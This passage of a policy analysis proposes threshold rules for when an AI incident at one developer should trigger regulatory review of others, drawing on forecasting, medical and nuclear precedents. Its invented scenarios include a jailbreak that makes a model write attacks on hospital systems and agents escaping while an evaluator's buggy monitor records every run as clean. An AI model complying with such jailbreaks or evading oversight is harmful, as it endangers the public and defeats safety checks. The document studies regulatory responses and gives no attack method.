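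If the government only wants to question developers, a license condition like the NRC's would fix the omission fairly easily. Ordering repairs or suspensions would need more, because the law would have to say how much the government must know about developer B before it can act on what happened at developer A.

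## When should one developer's incident trigger review of the others?

The bills in Congress define an incident largely by what happened at one developer and how much harm it did or could have done, which isn't enough to decide whether to review the others. Whether it was a disaster or a harmless near miss, an incident at developer A is a good reason to review developer B if it reveals a fault that B probably shares, and a poor one if its cause is peculiar to A. A sensible trigger would weigh the harm the fault could do, and the chance that B shares it, against the burden of the response.

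### A rule from weather forecasting

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a simple model that meteorologists use for decisions of this kind. A person can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and lose L if it comes. If the chance of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the person should pay whenever p is greater than C/L. One study Richardson cites puts this ratio at 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a highway authority should send out its trucks when the chance of ice is above 12.5%, even though most trips at that level will be unnecessary.

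In Richardson's model, protection always works. A regulator's measures often don't, so its version of the rule needs another term, e, for the share of the loss that a measure averts. The measure is worth its cost if p × e × L is greater than C, which gives a threshold of:

p* = C/(eL)

Here p is the chance that B has the fault, and L is the expected loss if B has it and nobody acts. L already allows for the possibility that no harm follows, so if the fault has a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, L is $500 million. C is the cost to everyone, including B's customers.

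The table uses that value of L and invented figures for three measures. An information demand averts half the loss because a developer that has to look for a fault will often find and repair it.

| Measure | C | e | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Better than the next weaker measure if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information demand** | $5 million | 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| **Tests with restrictions** | $50 million | 0.8 | 12.5% | 30% |
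| **Suspension** | $400 million | 1 | 80% | Never |

The regulator should act on the last column. Suspending B is never the best choice in this example, because it costs $350 million more than tests with restrictions and averts at most another $100 million in expected losses. When p is 90%, suspension averts $450 million for $400 million, which is better than doing nothing, but tests with restrictions avert $360 million for $50 million. Tests with restrictions are better than doing nothing when p is above 12.5%, but the regulator does better to start with questions unless p is above 30%.

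The best response depends on how dangerous the fault is. If L is $5 billion, then above 3% tests with restrictions are better than questions, and above 35% suspension is better than restrictions. If L is only $50 million, questions are worth asking above 20%, and neither stronger measure is ever worth its cost.

A regulator could estimate C and e for its standard measures in advance and publish them. After an incident it would need to estimate only p, using design records and tests, and L, which will usually be the less certain of the two. Richardson notes that the model assumes people can quantify their losses and care only about the long-run average. A regulator may reasonably care more about one catastrophe than about many small losses that add up to the same amount. It can allow for this by using a higher L, as long as it explains the increase.

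### When to test before acting

Doctors have adapted the same reasoning to cases where they can test before deciding on treatment. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain that a test gives a doctor two thresholds instead of one. The test can affect the decision only if the probability of disease lies between them. Below the lower threshold, the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above the upper one, it would be too likely to leave untreated even after a negative result.

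Suppose the regulator will impose restrictions on B if the probability p that B has the fault exceeds 30%. The regulator also has a quick test that catches 80% of developers with the fault and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the lower threshold for p is about 5% and the upper threshold is about 66%. If p is 20%, the regulator should test B first. If p is 75%, it should impose the restrictions immediately and test B afterward to see whether it can lift them.

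Doctors' thresholds are much higher than the formula's. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations mostly supported treating tuberculosis at a probability of 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because they feel worse about harming a patient with unnecessary treatment than about harm from untreated disease. Among 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they gave by intuition.

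The intuitive figures may be right, since doctors may know about costs that the formula omits. But regulators probably have the same bias, because a company that loses money from a needless shutdown will complain, while people saved by a shutdown will never know it. The NRC's inspector general accused the agency of wanting "absolute proof" before it would close Davis-Besse. Writing down a threshold before an incident would make this bias easier to notice, though the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX shows that an agency can quantify a risk and still choose too weak a remedy.

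### Three invented incidents

An intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to enter A's systems and copy unreleased research. The regulator puts the chance that B has the same problem at 1%, with L at $500 million. That chance is too low to justify an information demand, but a notice that cost $100,000 and averted 5% of the loss would be worth sending at any chance above 0.4%, so the regulator sends one. A week later, investigators discover that the password leaked from a login service that B also uses. The chance is now perhaps 40%, and the regulator orders B to replace its passwords and check its access records. Those steps cost far less than $50 million, so a much lower chance would have been enough to justify them.

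A researcher uses a jailbreak to get A's model to write working attacks on hospital computers. The regulator tries the same jailbreak on the other developers' models in a secure facility. It works repeatedly on B's model and fails on C's, so the regulator puts the chance of a shared fault at 90% for B and 10% for C. If L is $500 million, B must block such requests until its model passes a retest, while C only has to answer questions. If the jailbreak instead helps people make a biological weapon and L is $5 billion, the same probabilities justify suspending B's model and imposing tests with restrictions on C's.

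*A failure at a common evaluator.* An outside firm, V, has tested agents from A, B and C to see whether they try to escape. After A's agents escape, V discovers that a bug in its software recorded every run as clean. Before V's test, the regulator had put the chance that B's agents had the same fault as A's at 25%. V's clean report lowered the figure to about 6%, assuming the test caught 80% of developers with the fault and never flagged one without it. The report is now worthless, so the figure returns to at least 25%, although nothing has changed at B. The regulator sends an information demand to all of V's clients, including those whose models have nothing else in common with A's, requiring them to have another evaluator repeat the test and to report the results.

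### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a broader trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development, and other developers would be told and would pause related work. They would resume only after the capability had been analyzed, precautions were in place and certain safety thresholds had demonstrably been met.

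The paper describes four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause.

The proposal makes most sense for a capability that other developers are about to reach. If A finds that its new model can design a dangerous virus, and B is training a model of similar size with similar methods, both p and L are high. Pausing training also leaves existing products on the market, so it disrupts customers less than a suspension. But the proposal works poorly for a bug in A's filter, because B would have to stop work before anyone asked whether it used the filter. It also gives developers an incentive to test carelessly, since those that do will find fewer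 dangerous capabilities and cause fewer pauses.

Alaga and Schuett recognized that pausing together might violate antitrust law, and public statements about slowing down have already led to a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules. The second and third versions of coordinated pausing would be easier to challenge in court than a few public statements, because they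 require an actual agreement.

Antitrust officials have shown little interest in a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Guidance would offer limited protection, since it mainly describes what the agencies will do and doesn't stop customers from suing.

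The legally required version avoids most of this trouble, because each developer obeys the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved toward this approach. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested on November 30 that Congress let the government block training or releases, and that it require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. The pause would apply to every new model, with or without an incident.

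### If every model can be jailbroken

Anthropic argued in June that the industry would come to a standstill if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. It is right that the probability of other developers sharing the fault is no use here. If the fault is "someone can jailbreak this model in some way", that probability is close to 100% for every developer, and a trigger based on it alone would go off constantly.

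Even if B certainly has the fault, the threshold rule can still rule out action, because L may be too small to justify it. In the worked example, L must be above $10 million to justify an information demand, above $62.5 million for tests with restrictions and above $400 million for suspension. For a jailbreak, L should include only the harm beyond what people can already cause with other tools.

In June, people disagreed about how much harm the technique added. Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If she is right, the added harm was probably too small to justify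 anything stronger than questions. If officials were right that the technique gave access to Fable 5's full abilities, the harm could have been large enough to justify restricting Fable 5 and testing its rivals.

A loose trigger also makes later warnings less useful. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adapts the forecasting model to people who act on only some warnings. If developers act on 90% of notices at first but only 45% after a series of false alarms, each notice averts half as much harm. This is mainly a problem for notices, since a developer can't legally ignore an order.

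### Will developers stop reporting?

A developer may not report an incident if it expects the report to trigger a review of the whole industry. Amazon's experience in June is unlikely to have encouraged reporting. Andy Jassy mentioned the Fable 5 jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The export controls followed the next day. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched".

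The law can punish concealment, but the fine has to be large enough. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if:

fine for concealment × chance of discovery > cost of reporting

If a developer that hides an incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, and reporting it would lead to questions that cost the developer $5 million, a fine above $25 million is enough to make reporting cheaper on average. If reporting would lead to a suspension that costs $400 million, the fine has to be above $2 billion. A report should therefore automatically trigger only questions, and any stronger measure should depend on the answers. The regulator can promise not to suspend anyone just for filing a report, though it can't promise that no suspension will follow.

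Reviewing the whole class may even make it easier for A to report. If the regulator questions only A, A's engineers spend a month on the answers while B and C work on their next models. If B and C have to answer too, A falls less far behind them.

### Rivals and innocent developers

A company could use the review process against a competitor by reporting trivial faults or exaggerating real ones. The regulator should treat any report from a competitor as a tip, reproduce the problem itself, and run the same test on the reporting company's own models. Testing those models would discourage developers from presenting a shared weakness as a rival's alone. It might also discourage some honest reports, so a developer that reports a fault it shares should get time to repair it.

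Larger companies could benefit without reporting anyone. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. He has a point about cost. An information demand that costs $5 million to answer would be minor for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, but it could ruin a startup. The regulator should ask small developers fewer questions, and the rule will often exempt them anyway because a weak model usually has a small L. A small model that people can download and strip of its safeguards may be an exception.

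Favoritism by the government is harder to prevent. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could restrict one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and let developers go to court. If the regulator also published its estimates of p, L and C for each developer, B could ask a judge why the regulator had restricted its model but not that of a competitor with the same estimates.

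Restrictions will impose costs on some developers that don't have the fault. If the regulator restricts ten developers that each have a 30% chance of having it, it should expect seven of them not to have it. The rule includes their costs in C, much as the backfit rule requires the NRC to count the cost of a new pump, but it doesn't reimburse anyone. License fees could pay for the regulator's tests and for outside reviewers, so that developers without the fault would bear only the cost of their own staff time and lost sales. Fast testing would probably help them more, because most of the cost of a restriction builds up day by day.

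### When France lost its reactors

If a regulator suspends several developers at once, customers lose the substitutes too. France had a similar experience with electricity in 2022.

In late 2021, the state-controlled utility EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux 1, one of its 56 reactors. The pipes were stainless steel, which engineers had considered resistant to this kind of cracking. EDF shut down the four reactors of the same design, known as N4, and brought forward inspections at others, according to the French nuclear regulator, ASN. In all, EDF shut down about fifteen reactors or kept them offline longer than planned.

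After more than 112 laboratory examinations of pipe samples, EDF classed 16 reactors as vulnerable and the other 40 as only slightly vulnerable or not vulnerable (*Universal Registration Document 2022*, EDF). Vulnerability depended mainly on the shape of the pipes and the stresses on them, so EDF could sort the reactors by design. ASN approved EDF's inspection strategy on July 26, 2022, more than six months after the discovery.

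By August 2022, less than 35% of the country's nuclear capacity was available, and nuclear output for the year fell by nearly 23%, according to Enerdata's *EDF's power generation in France reached a record low in 2022*. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980, according to grid operator figures reported by Zawya. EDF lost €17.9 billion (World Nuclear News, *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages*). The cracks caused only part of this, because EDF was also catching up on maintenance it had postponed during the pandemic.

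In the worked example, suspending B alone costs $400 million. If suspending every major developer at once raised the cost to $600 million each, the threshold for a fault with an L of $500 million would be 120%, so no amount of evidence would justify the suspension. The regulator could instead start by suspending the developers most likely to have the fault, as EDF did with the N4 reactors, and let the others operate under restrictions until it has tested them.

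ASN had been warning since 2013 that France needed spare generating capacity in case several reactors developed the same fault. AI developers can provide a reserve more cheaply by keeping older models running. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models stayed available. A license could require each developer to keep an earlier model without the same fault ready for hospitals and other essential customers.

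### Ending the review

Each developer should be able to leave the review separately, in any of three ways:

- It shows that it never had the suspect feature, for example because it never used the supplier.
- Tests and a search of its records reduce the chance of a fault to below the threshold.
- It repairs the fault and passes a retest that includes new variations of the original attack.

The whole review should end when investigators trace the incident to something only developer A did, or when no developers remain under review. It should also lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator gives new reasons to continue it, as an order under the FRONTIER Act would.

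When deciding whether to continue a measure, the regulator should ignore what people have already spent and compare the cost of continuing with the harm it would prevent. A new filter may cost a lot to build but very little to run, so B might as well keep it even if the chance of a fault has fallen to 5%. A suspension costs roughly as much on its fortieth day as on its first, so the regulator needs to keep justifying it.

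The conditions for leaving review must also be possible to meet and to check. In June, officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to build guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). A competitor could not have worked out from either statement what it needed to do. A usable condition would be that the original jailbreak and a stated number of variations succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, with the harmless requests that the new filter blocks counted separately.

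Anthropic's latest voluntary delay has a similar weakness. The company postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by then, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A company can set those terms for its own pause, but developer B could not plan if a regulator told it that a delay would be extended whenever the regulator was not satisfied.

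Routine checks should continue after the main review ends. At the start of 2023, EDF added inspections for the cracks to its regular maintenance. By March it had found another defect at the Penly 1 reactor, in a weld that workers had repaired twice during construction. EDF then identified 320 repaired welds across the fleet, ranked 69 as the most sensitive, and arranged to inspect them sooner during planned maintenance shutdowns. An AI regulator could similarly add the jailbreak to the standard tests for every new model, and reopen the review if a model fails.
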